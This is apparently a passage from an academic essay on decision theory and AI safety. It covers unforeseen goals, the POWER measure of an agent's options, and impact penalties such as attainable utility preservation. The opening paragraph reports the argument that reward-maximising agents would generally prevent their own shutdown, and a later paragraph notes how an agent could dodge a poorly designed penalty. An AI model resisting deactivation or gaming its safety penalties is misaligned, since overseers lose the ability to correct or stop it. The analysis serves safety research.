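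Abandonment also matters for AI systems, because a developer may deploy one on the understanding that someone will switch it off if it misbehaves. Turner and colleagues warn that this plan might fail, because agents that maximise average reward would generally prevent their own deactivation if they could. If deployment has the same payoffs as the product trial, and q is the chance that the off-switch fails when someone needs it, deployment is worth 10 − 20q. The developer should therefore value the right to switch the system off according to how likely the off-switch is to work and how likely somebody is to use it.

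### Goals nobody has thought of

Adner and Levinthal connect open-ended projects with the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where an outcome comes from a well-specified probability distribution, and uncertainty, where nobody can specify one. An unforeseen goal is a hard case of uncertainty, because nobody can assign a probability to a goal before thinking of it.

Economists call such surprises unforeseen contingencies. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) surveys two approaches. One models what a person knows and what she is unaware of, for example by giving her a list of possibilities written in a poorer vocabulary than the full list. The other studies her choices.

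The choice-based approach uses Kreps's theorem. Dekel and colleagues note that Kreps reinterpreted the theorem in 1992 as a model of unforeseen contingencies. Suppose a diner suspects that something will change her mind before dinner but can't say what, so she books the restaurant with the longer menu. An economist can still treat her as if she had a list of possible tastes, and Dekel and colleagues show that the size of this list measures her uncertainty about what may happen.

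The robot's owner could reveal her uncertainty in the same way. Suppose that, among the goals she can name, the closet has a probability of 80 per cent and the workshop and garage have 10 per cent each. Parking the robot in the closet is then worth 0.8 and parking it in the hall is worth 0.2. If she still chooses the hall, she may be allowing for a job that she has not thought of. Let u be the weight she gives to such jobs, and assume that the hall would serve them perfectly and the closet not at all. The hall is better when

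0.2(1 − u) + u > 0.8(1 − u)

which requires u to be above 0.375. Her choice therefore implies that she gives more than a 37.5 per cent weight to jobs outside her list.

This calculation expresses vague caution as a number, but it can't show that the number is right. It also assumes that the hall would serve an unforeseen job perfectly. If the hall would achieve only half of what such a job requires, u has to be above 0.55. Nobody can check either assumption without knowing something about the missing jobs.

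Later choices can reveal that a list was incomplete. Ahn and Sarver suggest that a taste may have been unforeseen if a person didn't account for it when she chose a menu. A diner might treat soup as worthless when she books a restaurant, then order it when she arrives. The robot's owner could likewise record the jobs that surprised her and use the record to choose a larger u next time. But the record can't restore options she has already lost. If the robot is locked in the closet when a surprising job comes up, she learns that her list was too short, but the robot still can't do the job.

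### Choosing among the repairs

The most direct way to choose a goal distribution is to base it on the tasks an agent will face. Suppose the owner's records show that 45 per cent of past jobs were in the workshop, 45 per cent in the garage and 10 per cent in the closet. These shares give the junction a POWER of 0.91, the hall 0.90 and the closet 0.10. If the owner also knows what each job is worth in money, she can put the rewards on a common scale. This approach answers Thorstad's complaint about theorems that ignore the designers, and it suits an owner deciding where to park her robot.

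The records are less suitable for a safety penalty because they describe the jobs people wanted done, whereas the designer is worried about an agent that has learned to pursue something else. She would need evidence about the goals that training produces, including mistaken ones such as collecting keys. The records also give no weight to jobs that nobody has requested yet.

A designer who doesn't trust a single distribution can use a range of them. She might think, for example, that the closet's share of goals is between 10 and 80 per cent, with the workshop and garage splitting the rest equally.

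| Position | POWER if the closet has 10% | POWER if the closet has 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Hall | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Closet | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The junction ranks first throughout this range, so she can prefer it without knowing the exact share. The hall and the closet swap ranks when the closet's share reaches 50 per cent.

If she must choose between two positions whose ranking can reverse, she also needs a decision rule, and different rules can give different results. Suppose she has to give an agent either Tarsney's veto or his boost, without knowing whether the agent is easily pleased or hard to please. The boost has the better worst case, with a value of 1/2 compared with 1/3 for the veto. But if she wants to minimise the most the agent could lose from a wrong choice, the two are equal, because each can fall short of the other by 1/6.

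A modeller could instead leave such pairs unranked, as Tarsney's relations do. That is sensible for a forecaster, who can decline to make a prediction, but a penalty must assign a number to every action, even if the number is zero. If it penalized an agent only for moving to a position that includes all its old options and more, the agent could avoid the penalty by giving up one trivial option while gaining a thousand important ones. Counting relabelled copies of the old options as included would prevent this, but it treats all outcomes as interchangeable, so the modeller could again change the ranking by splitting outcomes.

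A more cautious penalty would be based on the largest gain in POWER that an action brings under any distribution in the range. Suppose the robot is at the junction and will enter the closet by default. Entering the hall instead could give it up to 0.8 more POWER. If the hall is the default, entering the closet could give it up to 0.6 more. The penalty would therefore discourage whichever move is not the default. Attainable utility preservation similarly penalizes changes that help with some goals and hurt others. Both methods have the drawback that they discourage more ordinary actions as the range of goals widens. A designer can narrow the range only by learning more about the tasks people will want done and the goals that training tends to produce.
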